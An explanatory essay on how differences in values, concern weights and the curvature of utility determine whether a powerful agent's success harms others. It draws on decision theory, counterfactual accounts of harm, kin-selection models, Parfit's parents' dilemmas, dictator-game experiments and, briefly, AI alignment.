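# Differences between human values and the harm one powerful optimiser can do to others

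## What it means for one agent's success to harm another

People value different things, and most care more about themselves and their families than about strangers. When people have roughly equal power, these differences lead to bargaining, voting, lawsuits and compromise. The differences matter more when one party, such as a government, company, wealthy family or AI system, is far better than the rest at getting what it wants, because the others can no longer hold it to a compromise. Whether its success leaves other people worse off depends on how its values relate to theirs, how hard it pursues its goals, and whether both sides need the same land, money or energy. Economists, moral philosophers and researchers in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act on human values) have each worked on parts of this problem.

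### Agents and utility functions

An agent is anything that chooses between options according to what it values. Philosophers usually mean a single person, but the term also covers a group with a settled way of deciding and an AI system acting for someone.

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much an agent values them. Those values can be unselfish. A nurse who cares only about her patients has a utility function that ranks their recovery highest. As Arbital's online explainer *Utility function* points out, someone who picks chocolate ice cream wants the ice cream rather than utility, which only records how strongly they want it relative to other things.

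The numbers come from choices under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can measure how far apart the three cities are in her preferences by offering her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raising the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4. The second set of numbers is four times the first plus one (u′ = 4u + 1), and both represent the same preferences. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. The zero point and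 the unit are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

It follows that two people's utilities have no common scale. The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend to give it to. If two of the friends, Anna and Ben, each have a utility of 0 for an evening at home and 1 for the concert, the total is 1 whoever goes. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten makes the total 10 if he goes and 1 if Anna goes, although nothing about Ben or his choices has changed. Two people might even rank every outcome and lottery identically, and so make the same choices, while one finds the best outcomes wonderful and the other finds them merely tolerable.

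Harsanyi thought such comparisons were meaningful. People make them all the time, and he thought economists had exaggerated the difficulty. He held that a person's utility depends on their circumstances and on psychological traits that come from genes, upbringing and experience, and that the laws connecting these are the same for everyone. An observer can estimate these laws, though often badly, and worse across cultures, but a mistaken judgement still has meaning. He admitted that some cases may be hopeless, such as working out how much pleasure devotees of a very esoteric kind of abstract art get from it.

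That is a sensible answer for hunger, illness and concert tickets. But it rests on an assumption that we cannot derive from people's choices alone, and which matters more for some questions about harm than for others. We need only Ben's own ranking to tell whether one outcome is worse for him than another, but somebody has to choose a common scale before we can tell whether his loss outweighs Anna's gain.

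### Optimisation power

Optimisation power is how high in its own ranking an agent can push the outcome. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring it using the fraction of possible outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it got. This fraction is the chance that a random draw would have done as well, and the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal is the optimisation power in bits.

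An agent that gets the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes has achieved 10 bits of optimisation, because a random draw would do as well once in 1,024 tries, and 1,024 is 2¹⁰. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), getting the second best of eight outcomes is worth 2 bits, because two of the eight (a quarter) are at least that good. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes at least as good as the one the agent got, so 20 bits corresponds to about one outcome in a million.

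The measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so the second-best of three earns the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Attempts to use the utilities themselves are complicated by their arbitrary zero and unit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes one version that sets the zero at the worst outcome, but its score can be shrunk towards nothing by adding a catastrophe that has no chance of happening. The score also depends on what was likely to happen anyway, so getting a taco scores higher in the desert than in Berkeley. Yudkowsky himself accepted that nobody can calculate the exact score for most real problems.

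A commenter on his essay objected that wealth and political power also let people reach unlikely goals, so the measure does not isolate intelligence. This is an advantage for studying harm, because a farmer who loses his land is harmed whether the other side was clever, rich or well connected.

Bits measure success by only one agent's ranking of outcomes. An outcome in the top thousandth of Bob's ranking could be anywhere in Sally's, including at the top.

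### Harm and shortfall

An agent harms a person when it brings about an outcome that the person values less than what would have happened without the agent. A shortfall is the gap between what a person gets and the best outcome for that person. A person can have a shortfall without being harmed, though people often confuse the two. Suppose Harsanyi's ticket goes to Anna and Ben stays home. Ben would also have stayed home if the ticket's owner had not existed, so the owner has not harmed him. Yet Ben's shortfall is 1, the largest possible on the scale from 0 (home) to 1 (concert).

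Now suppose the owner is also a billionaire. Ben's shortfall grows enormously, because the best outcome for him now includes a good part of the owner's money, but the owner still hasn't harmed him. As an agent becomes able to do more for people, their shortfalls grow even if it does nothing to them. It harms them only if they end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

This way of defining harm belongs to a family that philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account: something harms you if you would have been better off without it. Adam Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, still describes counterfactual accounts as the dominant ones, though he is a critic. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the idea into a formula. Pick a default action to compare with, such as giving no treatment. For each way things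 might have gone, subtract the person's actual utility from the utility they would have had under the default, count the result only if it is positive, and take the average:

expected harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))]

Their main example shows why the average outcome is a poor guide to harm. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is the same. But half of the people whom treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so it harms one patient in ten, while treatment 1 harms nobody. Both treatments raise survival by 30 percentage points, which is all benefit for treatment 1 but 40 points of benefit minus 10 of harm for treatment 2. An agent that looks only at the net figure has no reason to prefer either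 treatment, and will accept any amount of harm as long as the benefit is slightly larger.

Whether an act harms someone depends on the baseline it is compared with. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a standard problem case in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. If the baseline is what would have happened had he not decided to keep them, Batman has harmed Robin, because Robin would have received the clubs and been better off. That seems wrong. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a default level of utility, roughly what the person could reasonably expect, and count an act as harmful only if it causes an outcome below that level. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so Batman did not harm him. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received a new set every season, he would have had reason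 to expect them, and keeping them would have harmed him. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters live partly on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects them.

Comparing with a world without the agent also gives the right answer about the golf clubs, since without Batman there would be no clubs for Robin. The answer about the American waiter is less comfortable. Without the customer there would be no tip either, so the missing tip is a shortfall rather than a harm. Anyone who thinks the waiter has a real grievance is using a different and often disputed baseline, namely what people owe each other. Leaving entitlements out lets two people agree on whether harm occurred without first agreeing on what is fair, but it also means that some broken promises and some neglect no longer count as harm.

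Backup causes are also a problem for the simple comparison. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just as a rebel group is about to attack it and kill everyone there. The refugees would have died without the drone, so the simple comparison finds no harm, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept. Beckers and colleagues propose holding fixed what actually happened with the backup cause, which here is that the rebels never killed anyone. If we keep that fact and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb harmed them. This matters for powerful agents with rivals, because such an agent can nearly always claim that if it had not taken something, a rival would have.

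### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose a town has to choose a route for a new road. Two residents might disagree because only one of them expects the northern route to flood. They might agree on every forecast and still disagree, because one cares most about journey times across the whole town and the other about an old wood in the way. Or each might want the road to run past somebody else's house. The argument could sound much the same in all three cases, but different things would settle it.

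Better information can end a disagreement about facts. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, warns that the preferences people reveal through their choices may rest on false information. An agent with false beliefs can badly harm people whose values it shares completely, and more power makes the harm worse. But the agent would regret the harm, and it will change course if it learns the truth in time.

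Information does not settle a clash between impersonal goals, which make no reference to the person who has them. One person may think the universe should contain as much bliss as possible, and another as much beauty as possible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering. The two camps have much in common, including their styles of thinking, but if they could remake the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Some people hope that such differences would fade with enough reflection, which Carlsmith regards as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

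Agent-relative values are another source of conflict. An agent-relative value refers to its holder, as "my children do well" does. The philosopher Derek Parfit introduced the term for moral theories that give different agents different aims, in contrast to agent-neutral theories, which give everyone the same aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a phone call. If my reason to call a friend is that the call would make someone happy, I have just as much reason to call a stranger who would be equally pleased. If my reason is that the call would make *my friend* happy, it doesn't apply to calling a stranger or a friend of yours.

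Two people can hold the same value, word for word, and want opposite things. Carlsmith writes that "Bob wants blah-for-Bob, and Sally, blah-for-Sally." Suppose Bob and Sally agree on every fact and both believe that parents should put their own children first. They would give the same answers to a questionnaire about their values, but if the local school has one place left, each will want it for their own child. Neither has an error to correct.

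Agent-relative values can be unselfish, as when a father goes hungry so that his daughter can eat. Many people regard such values as duties. Deontological views of ethics recognise duties besides the duty to do the most good. On such a view, I must care for my family and you must care for yours, and, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* puts it, "we have distinct aims." These values do not always conflict. Bob's children and Sally's can both do well if the school has two places, and much depends on how families come to divide what is scarce.

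### Why AI raises the stakes

Gabriel divides AI alignment into a technical problem, how to get a system to act on a given set of values, and a normative one, which values those should be and whose. Progress on the technical problem makes the normative one more urgent. Rulers and rich people have always had to work through other people, who have values of their own and can refuse, stall or quit. An AI system that faithfully served one person would act on that person's values, including their attachment to their own family, without this resistance, and a capable enough system would do so with more power than any individual has ever had. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe that most technical discussion of alignment has dealt with one person and one agent, and they argue that researchers also need to consider how to align systems with many different people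 at once. They quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". If only one person chooses that purpose, how everyone else fares depends largely on how much that person cares about them.

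## How concern for one's own family shapes what others receive

Most people care about strangers, but less than they care about their own children. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth described a person between egoism and utilitarianism, for whom a neighbour's utility "counts for a fraction". Alger and Weibull (2009) quote him in *Kinship, Incentives and Evolution* at the start of their model of two siblings. Each sibling in the model multiplies the other's utility by a number between 0 and 1. This number is the concern weight, w. An agent with w = 0 is indifferent to the other person, and an agent with w = 1 values the other's good as much as its own.

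### Dividing a stock between two families

Suppose Family A controls R units of some resource, such as land or money, and decides how much of it Family B receives. Suppose also that each family's utility is the logarithm of what it has. A logarithm rises by the same amount with every doubling, so going from 10 units to 20 is worth as much as going from 50 to 100. If A keeps a units and B gets b, A chooses the division that maximises

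log a + w·log b, where a + b = R.

An extra unit adds 1/a to this total if A keeps it and w/b if B gets it. A can go on improving the total by moving units from one side to the other until these two amounts are equal, which happens when b = w·a. Since a and b add up to R,

b = R·w/(1 + w).

With 100 units and a concern weight of 0.1, B gets 9.1 and A keeps 90.9.

If B would have had 40 units without A, A has harmed it by taking nearly 31 of them. B's share grows in proportion to the stock, so A could make up for this by producing more, but B gets back to 40 only when R reaches 440. Above 440, B is better off because of A. With 1,000 units, B gets 91, more than twice what it would have had without A, although its shortfall is now 909.

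So far, A could take from B as well as give. In Alger and Weibull's model the richer sibling can only give, which changes the result a great deal. The richer sibling gives only if w times the value of one more unit to the poorer sibling exceeds that unit's value to the richer one. With logarithmic utility, this means w must exceed the poorer sibling's income divided by the richer one's. If A owns 60 units and B owns 40, w must exceed two thirds. A concern weight of 0.1 is far too low, so A gives nothing and B keeps its 40.

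A starts to give once it owns more than 400 units, which with B's 40 makes a total of 440 again. With a concern weight of 0.1, A would like to take from B below that total and give to B above it. Secure property therefore protects B exactly when A's concern is too weak to do so. B is in danger from an agent powerful enough to ignore B's ownership but not productive enough to make up for what it takes.

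### How quickly extra resources lose their value

The result in that example depends largely on utility being logarithmic. If utility is linear, each unit is worth as much as the last. A unit is worth 1 to A if A keeps it and w if B gets it, so A keeps everything whenever w is below 1. B therefore gets nothing even if A's family counts B's good at 99% of its own.

Economists often cover the cases in between with a family of utility functions called constant relative risk aversion, because the same number, s, describes both how fast extra resources lose value and how much a person dislikes gambling with them. An extra unit is worth 1/yˢ to someone who already has y units. Linear utility is s = 0 and the logarithm is s = 1. For someone with s = 0.5, a coin toss that leaves them with either 50 or 200 units is as good as having 113 units for certain. The equivalent is 100 units at s = 1, 80 at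 s = 2 and 59 at s = 5.

A now stops moving units when 1/aˢ = w/bˢ, so B's share relative to A's is w to the power 1/s. Alger and Weibull derive the same ratio for their siblings. The percentages of the whole stock that go to B are:

| Concern weight | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1% | 9% | 24% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 33% | 41% | 47% |

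Curvature, s, affects what B receives as much as A's concern for B, w. An agent with w = 0.01 and s = 5 leaves B more than an agent with w = 0.5 and s = 0.5, who cares fifty times as much. Curvature also changes how much A must produce before B breaks even. If w = 0.1 and B would otherwise have had 40 units, the stock must reach 4,040 units when s = 0.5, 440 when s = 1, and about 167 when s = 2.

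These numbers assume that both families have the same utility function, measured on a common scale. Somebody has to choose that scale, as with Harsanyi's concert ticket. If the scale made all of B's utilities ten times larger, the same choices by A would correspond to a concern weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1.

Saturation is the point at which more resources add almost nothing to an agent's utility. Suppose A values every unit equally up to 50 and has no use for more. Out of 100 units, it keeps 50 and gives B the other 50, whether the weight w it places on B is 0.9 or 0.001. B can no longer count on the surplus only when w = 0, because A then has no reason to give it away rather than leave it idle.

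Logarithmic utility never saturates, and none of the percentages in the table depend on the size of the stock. A family with s = 1 and w = 0.1 keeps 91% whether the stock is a hundred units or a galaxy. A gives away a larger fraction as it gets richer only if the value of extra consumption for itself falls faster than the value it places on extra help to others. Suppose A gets −1/a from its own consumption (the s = 2 case) and 0.001·log b from B's. It then sets b at 0.001·a², so it gives away 10 units out of 110, 1,000 out of 2,000, and 100,000 out of 110,000.

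Some people expect that once people were rich enough, their selfish and family wants would saturate and impartial goals would decide where most resources went. Carlsmith is as wary of this hope as of the hope that reflection would bring people's values together. He lists status among the things people want for themselves, and the desire for status is a good reason to doubt that these wants would saturate. A family that wants a comfortable house can have enough, but if it wants a better house than its neighbours have, more resources for everyone will not satisfy it, and giving some to the neighbours makes its want harder to satisfy.

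### Concern for each family and concern for all the others together

With many families, a concern weight of 0.01 has very different effects depending on whether it applies to each other family or to all of them combined. Suppose A divides the stock among 1,000 families, including itself, with logarithmic utility, and gives each of the other 999 a weight of 0.01. A then keeps 9.1% of the stock, and each other family gets one hundredth of that, or 0.091%. An equal division would give each family 0.1%, so the others get only about 9% less than an equal share, even though A gives each of them one hundredth of the weight it gives itself.

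If A instead gives all the others together a weight of 0.01, or about 0.00001 each, A keeps 99% of the stock. The other 999 families split the remaining 1%, so each gets about 0.001%, roughly a ninetieth of what it got in the first case.

The gap widens as the population grows. With ten million families, A would keep about 0.001% of the stock if it put a weight of 0.01 on each family, but 99% if it put that weight on the lump. The growth needed to prevent harm also differs. If each of the 1,000 families would have had 0.1 units without A, or 100 in total, an A that cares about each of them has to raise the stock to about 110 before the others break even, while an A that cares about the lump has to raise it to about 10,000.

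The difference also affects decisions that don't involve dividing anything. Suppose A can build a factory that would give A 1 unit of utility, but its pollution would reduce every other family's utility by 0.2. If A puts a weight on each family, the others' losses count for 0.01 × 999 × 0.2, or about 2, and A does not build. If A puts the weight on the lump, they count for 0.002, and A builds. A would then hold back only if the pollution reduced every other family's utility by more than 100.

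Knowing that a powerful family cares about other people "a little" is not enough to predict what it would do, because the phrase might describe either a weight on everyone else as a group or a weight on each person. A household that sets aside 1% of its income for charity, however many people need help, behaves as if it had a weight on the group. A household that would give up 1 unit of utility whenever this brought some stranger more than 100 units has a weight on each person.

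Even if A gives some weight to every other person, what they receive depends on the curvature of utility. Suppose A's weights on the 999 others add up to 9.99, nearly ten times its weight on itself. If utility is linear, A still keeps the entire stock, because it values each unit more in its own hands than in anyone else's.

### Why people favour their relatives

Evolutionary biology offers an explanation of why concern weights are higher for relatives. Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton proposed in 1964, states that natural selection favours helping a relative when

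r·b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r is how closely the two are related. Costs and benefits here are in fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring. For full siblings r is one half, so a tendency to help a sibling spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost. An animal that follows the rule behaves as if it had a concern weight equal to r. If two siblings shared food by the logarithmic model with w = 0.5, the one in control would keep two thirds.

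Biologists still argue about how widely Hamilton's rule applies. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) quotes one view that it almost never holds and another that it is as general as natural selection. He reports agreement that the classical rule works when fitness effects are linear and independent, meaning that each act of help adds the same amount whatever else happens. This limits the rule, since a meal does more for a starving brother than for a well-fed one. He derives wider rules that include the classical one as a special case. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* provides some support for the original rule from experiments with simulated robots. The rule correctly predicted when altruism would evolve, although the robots' genes interacted in ways that broke several of the usual assumptions. But fitness effects still added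 up simply in those experiments, so the results cannot settle the disagreement about cases where effects don't add up this way.

Alger and Weibull studied what happens when relatives can respond to each other's generosity. In their model, two siblings each choose how hard to work. Harder work raises the chance of a good harvest, and after the harvest the richer sibling can share with the poorer. Each child takes on the degree of altruism of its mother or father with equal probability. If a few less altruistic people appear in a population, a child who takes after one of them has a 50% chance of having a sibling who does too. A degree of altruism is stable when the children who have it do better on average than the children of such newcomers.

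When the siblings' effort is fixed and they only divide what they have, the stable concern weight is one half, as Hamilton's rule suggests. When they choose their effort, the stable weight is always below one half. A less altruistic sibling gives less and also works less, because part of the reason to work is to be able to help. The more altruistic sibling makes up some of the difference, so selfishness is more advantageous than it would be if effort were fixed.

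In the simulations, the stable weight was lower still in harsher environments, where bad harvests are worse or work is less productive. People in these environments work harder, so a sibling who slacks off saves more effort and can count on a hard-working brother or sister.

Siblings would do best, on average, if each valued the other's welfare as much as their own. Evolution does not produce this degree of altruism, because a population of such siblings would be easy to exploit. Siblings who are moderately altruistic can even work less than egoists would, because each relies on the other's help.

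Alger and Weibull's argument requires only that siblings tend to be similarly altruistic, which could result from a shared upbringing as well as from genes. The stable weight rises when people tend to marry others with similar family values, and falls when children copy values from the wider society.

Taken literally, Hamilton's rule gives unrelated strangers a concern weight of zero. But people often help strangers, and biologists have other explanations for this, including reciprocity and competition between groups. Kinship theory explains why people rank their relatives first better than it predicts how much weight everyone else gets, which has to be measured.

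### The rotten kid theorem

One person's concern can also change how other people behave. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1974 that a single caring member can make a whole family act in the common interest, even if everyone else is selfish. Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, explains that if the head of the household gives money to every child, those gifts determine how much each child ends up with. Each child gets more when the family's total income is higher, so even a selfish child has a reason to increase it.

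Suppose a parent earns 100 and two children earn 10 each. The parent has logarithmic utility and a concern weight of one half for each child, so divides the total of 120 into 60, 30 and 30. The daughter can do something that costs her 5 and earns her brother 9. The family's income would rise to 124, which the parent would divide into 62, 31 and 31. The daughter doesn't care about her brother, but she would gain 1 by helping him, because the parent would give more to her and less to him.

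Even when the theorem holds, two parties can have a common interest in a larger total while one of them is much worse off than it would have been alone. If Family A divides the whole stock with a concern weight of 0.1 for Family B, B receives one eleventh of any increase. B too therefore has a selfish reason to want the total to grow, even if A has just cut B's holding from 40 units to 9.1.

Bergstrom writes that the theorem also fails in models that make "slight concessions toward realism". If children value leisure as well as money, and leisure makes money more enjoyable, a child may take too much time off to draw larger gifts. If children can choose when to spend, a child may do better by spending everything now and relying on the parent later. The theorem can also fail when a family must make all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to move house or have another child. Family B has a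 similar problem if it has to work to increase the stock, because it does all the work and keeps one eleventh of what it produces.

Bergstrom found the general condition under which the theorem holds. Each child's utility must have the form

uᵢ = A(a)·xᵢ + Bᵢ(a),

where xᵢ is the money spent on child i and a stands for everything that the family members do. The term A(a) is the same for every child. In other words, an extra pound must add as much to one child's utility as to another's, whatever any of them has done. Otherwise a selfish child may prefer an action that lowers the family's income but makes it cheaper for the parent to please her than to please her brother.

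Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, argues that Becker's more striking conclusions depend on extra assumptions that lack empirical support. If a caring head of the family adjusted gifts to even things out, it should make no difference whether the husband or the wife received a given sum. Pollak thinks the evidence on married couples goes against this.

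He also criticises Becker's idea of altruism as too narrow. Becker's altruist cares about other people's utility, and so defers to their view of what is good for them. Real parents and spouses often care instead about what the other person consumes. A father might want his son to take piano lessons that the son hates. The concern weight in the division model represents Becker's kind of altruism. A family that cared a lot about B's piety or education, but little about what B wanted, might spend heavily on B and still leave B worse off by B's own ranking.

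### Parents' dilemmas

The division model has one powerful family. When many people of similar power all favour their own families, they can do badly even by their own standards. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives a series of examples he calls Parent's Dilemmas. In the first, two parents who cannot communicate can each save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm.

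| | You save your own child | You save my child |
|---|---|---|
| **I save my own child** | Both children suffer the greater harm | Mine suffers neither harm, yours suffers both |
| **I save your child** | Mine suffers both harms, yours suffers neither | Both children suffer the lesser harm |

Whatever you do, my child is better off if I save mine instead of yours, and the same is true for you. If we both do what is best for our own children, both children suffer the greater harm, though both could have suffered only the lesser one. Nobody in the example is selfish. Parfit points out that the problem arises because people give priority to someone, whether to themselves or to others.

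In a variant, each parent aims to be the one who benefits their child. You cannot achieve that aim for me, but you can enable me to do more for my child, and I can do the same for you. If we each look after our own child directly instead, we each end up able to give less.

Cases with only two parents are rare, but Parfit thinks cases with many are very common. In a fishing village with declining stocks, each fisherman's children eat slightly better if he doesn't limit his catch, whatever the others do. But if nobody limits their catch, all the children eat much worse than if everyone did. Governments that put their own citizens first can leave all their citizens worse off in the same way.

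Parfit calls a moral theory directly collectively self-defeating when, if everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are achieved less well than if nobody had followed it. Ordinary morality, which tells parents to put their own children first, is self-defeating in these cases, so he concludes that we should revise it to deal with them. Ideally, everyone should act in the way that better achieves each person's aims, which here means saving the other's child or limiting the catch.

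Because some people won't cooperate, Parfit adds a rule that a parent ought to contribute if enough others will. Suppose there are ten fishing families, and each family that holds back gives up 5 units of food but leaves enough fish in the sea to bring all ten families, itself included, 2 units each. If two families hold back, each gives up 5 units and gains only 4, so both are worse off than if nobody had held back. If three do, each gives up 5 and gains 6. The threshold is therefore three, and on Parfit's rule a family ought to hold back if it believes that at least three families will, counting itself. The family still needs a moral reason to hold back, because its own children would have 3 more units if it kept fishing while the others held back.

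Parfit argues that the point of the duty to protect one's children is that they come to no harm. If it didn't matter whether the children were harmed, morality would be a set of pointless rules for testing obedience. This is his answer to a defender of ordinary morality, who might say that the parents did their duty and nothing wrong, and that the result was unfortunate.

Another reply, that he tacitly assumes only the overall outcome matters, is mistaken. In his examples every parent fails by the standard of their own child's welfare, so no one has to add up benefits across children. For the same reason, his conclusion is not that parents should stop favouring their children whenever a stranger's child would benefit more.

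The most serious objection is that a similar argument would refute self-interest. Two selfish people can also end up worse off by each pursuing their own interests, and few people think this shows that self-interest is irrational. Parfit accepts the comparison but thinks the cases differ. A theory of self-interest is about what it is rational for one person to do, and it can succeed at that even if a group of such people does badly. On most views, morality is about how we should all act, so it has to work when we all follow it. He adds that if the two parents could talk, then under ordinary morality each should promise to save the other's child on condition that the other promised the same, because that would be the best thing each could do for their own child.

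Suppose two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live instead of six. Parfit accepts that loving parents may find it impossible not to save their own, and he thinks it better on the whole that parents love their children in this way, even if fewer children are saved as a result. He sees less excuse for governments, which ought to be able to set aside their priority for their own citizens when this would be better for the citizens of every country.

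The argument works only within a group whose members all lose when everyone puts their own family first. Parfit makes this point when he discusses Kant's question of whether a person could want a universal law that nobody helps strangers in distress. Most people could not, but he grants that the rich and powerful could, since they have bodyguards and attendants. Ten families who fish the same waters face a parents' dilemma, but a family that owns the waters and can keep the others out does not. Its children do best when it favours them, and no bargain of mutual restraint would leave them better off unless the other families have something it needs or can threaten something it values.

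## How much weight people give to others

When a powerful family needs nothing from other people, what those people receive depends on how much weight the family gives them and how quickly extra resources lose value for the family. Economists and psychologists estimate both by watching people divide money or asking how they would divide it. The sums are usually small, and the people who divide real money are often students.

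### Dividing money with a stranger

In a dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to pass to someone else, who has no say. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran a version in which 176 students from economics courses divided tokens with an anonymous partner, and varied how much a token was worth to each person. A student might divide 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 2 points if passed on. Every point paid 10 cents, and the experimenters carried out one of each student's decisions, chosen at random. When tokens were worth the same to both people, students gave away 23% on average, about as much as in earlier experiments.

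Changing the price of giving lets us distinguish how much people care about others from how curved their utility is. Someone with nearly linear utility gives a lot when giving is cheap and almost nothing when it is expensive, while someone with strongly curved utility tries to keep the two payoffs in balance at any price. All but three of the students chose consistently enough for a utility function to explain their decisions, but the functions differed widely. About 23% kept everything, 14% always made the two payoffs equal, and 6% gave each token to whoever would get more points from it.

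The other 57% resembled one of these types less exactly. Andreoni and Miller sorted them into three groups and fitted this function to each:

U = (a·xᵖ + (1 − a)·yᵖ)^(1/p)

Here x is the student's own payoff and y is the partner's. In the terms of the division model, the concern weight w is (1 − a)/a and the curvature s is 1 − p. Their estimates convert as follows:

| Group | Share of all students | w | s | Predicted gift at equal prices |
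|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly selfish | 24% | 0.32 | 0.38 | 5% |
| Nearly equalising | 16% | 0.53 | 1.35 | 38% |
| Nearly total-maximising | 16% | 0.74 | 0.33 | 28% |

The third group has the highest concern weight but gives less than the second, because its utility is closer to linear. The first group's weight of 0.32 looks high for people who give away a twentieth of the money. Assuming logarithmic utility would have produced an estimate of about 0.05. We therefore can't infer a concern weight from a gift alone, and most experiments don't vary the price of giving.

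The curvature in these estimates is hard to apply to large fortunes. Andreoni and Miller measured payoffs as gains during the experiment, and a student who gains three dollars more than her partner may still be the poorer of the two. Her wish to even out the payoffs may come from a norm about sharing windfalls, in which case it is weak evidence of how much she would value a second house.

They also found some spite. They gave 34 of the students fixed, unequal divisions of tokens and let them choose each token's value, from nothing to 10 cents. When the partner held 130 tokens and the student 10, about a fifth of the students chose less than 10 cents, reducing their own pay in order to reduce the partner's by more. Far fewer did so when they were ahead. For these students the concern weight is in effect negative when the other person is doing better, as one would expect of people who care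 about status.

### An angle for concern

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much a person cares about other people's payoffs relative to their own. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, designed a short test of it. Each of six questions offers a range of payoffs for oneself and another person. One range runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other, and the person marks the point they like best. The score is an angle:

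angle = arctan((mean payoff to other − 50) / (mean payoff to self − 50))

Someone who always chooses the most for the other person keeps an average of 70 and gives an average of 86.7. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 20 and 36.7, which gives an angle of 61.39°. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) show a respondent with an angle of 22.8° and a weight of 0.42, the tangent of that angle.

This conversion can mislead when weights are low. Suppose a person maximises their own payoff plus w times the other's. One question lets them raise the other's payoff from 15 to 85 without lowering their own, so they will do it for any w above zero. Every further gift lowers their own payoff. The one that takes least from them per unit given raises the other's payoff by 85 and lowers theirs by 35, so it is worth making only if w exceeds 35/85, or 0.41. Every weight between zero and 0.41 therefore leads to the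 same six answers and an angle of 7.82°, even though, in the division model with logarithmic utility, a weight of 0.01 leaves the other family 1% of the stock and a weight of 0.4 leaves it 29%.

When Murphy and colleagues tried the test on 56 people at a European university, the most common score was an angle of 7.82°. They describe the choices that produce this score as perfectly individualistic, though someone with no concern for the other person would have had no reason to prefer that they get 85 rather than 15. Across this test and two older ones, they classed about 59% of the participants as prosocial and 35% as individualistic. People's angles were stable, with a correlation of 0.915 between one week and the next. But in a separate group of 100 people, the angle correlated only weakly (0.239) with whether they cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better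 by defecting but both do better if both cooperate.

### How concern falls with distance

Most people care more about a close friend than an acquaintance, and *Social Discounting* (Jones and Rachlin, 2006) measured how quickly concern falls as closeness decreases. Participants imagined a list of people ranked by closeness, then chose between splitting $150 equally with person number N on the list and keeping some amount above $75 for themselves. Someone who is indifferent between the equal split and keeping $105 is willing to forgo $30 so that the other person gets $75. Their concern weight is 30/75, or 0.4, if we treat utility as linear over these amounts. Psychologists also call this weight a welfare trade-off ratio, meaning the most a person will give up per unit of benefit to the other.

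The amounts people would forgo followed a hyperbola:

v = V/(1 + kN)

V is the undiscounted value of the reward, v is its value when it goes to person N, and k measures how fast concern falls. If k is 0.05, the tenth-closest person has a weight of two thirds and the hundredth-closest a weight of one sixth. The participant would therefore forgo $12.50 to give the hundredth person $75.

The shape of the curve matters as much as k. *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses* contrasts the hyperbola with an exponential curve, which loses the same proportion of its value at each step. The exponential fitted Jones and Rachlin's data less well. An exponential curve that also gave the tenth person two thirds would give the hundredth less than 2%. If we extended both curves to eight billion people, the weights on everyone else would add up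 to about 400 times the weight on oneself with the hyperbola, but only 24 times with the exponential. No one can rank eight billion people by closeness, so this extrapolation is far outside the data. But it does show that concern for humanity as a whole can hardly be estimated from even good measurements of concern for friends and acquaintances.

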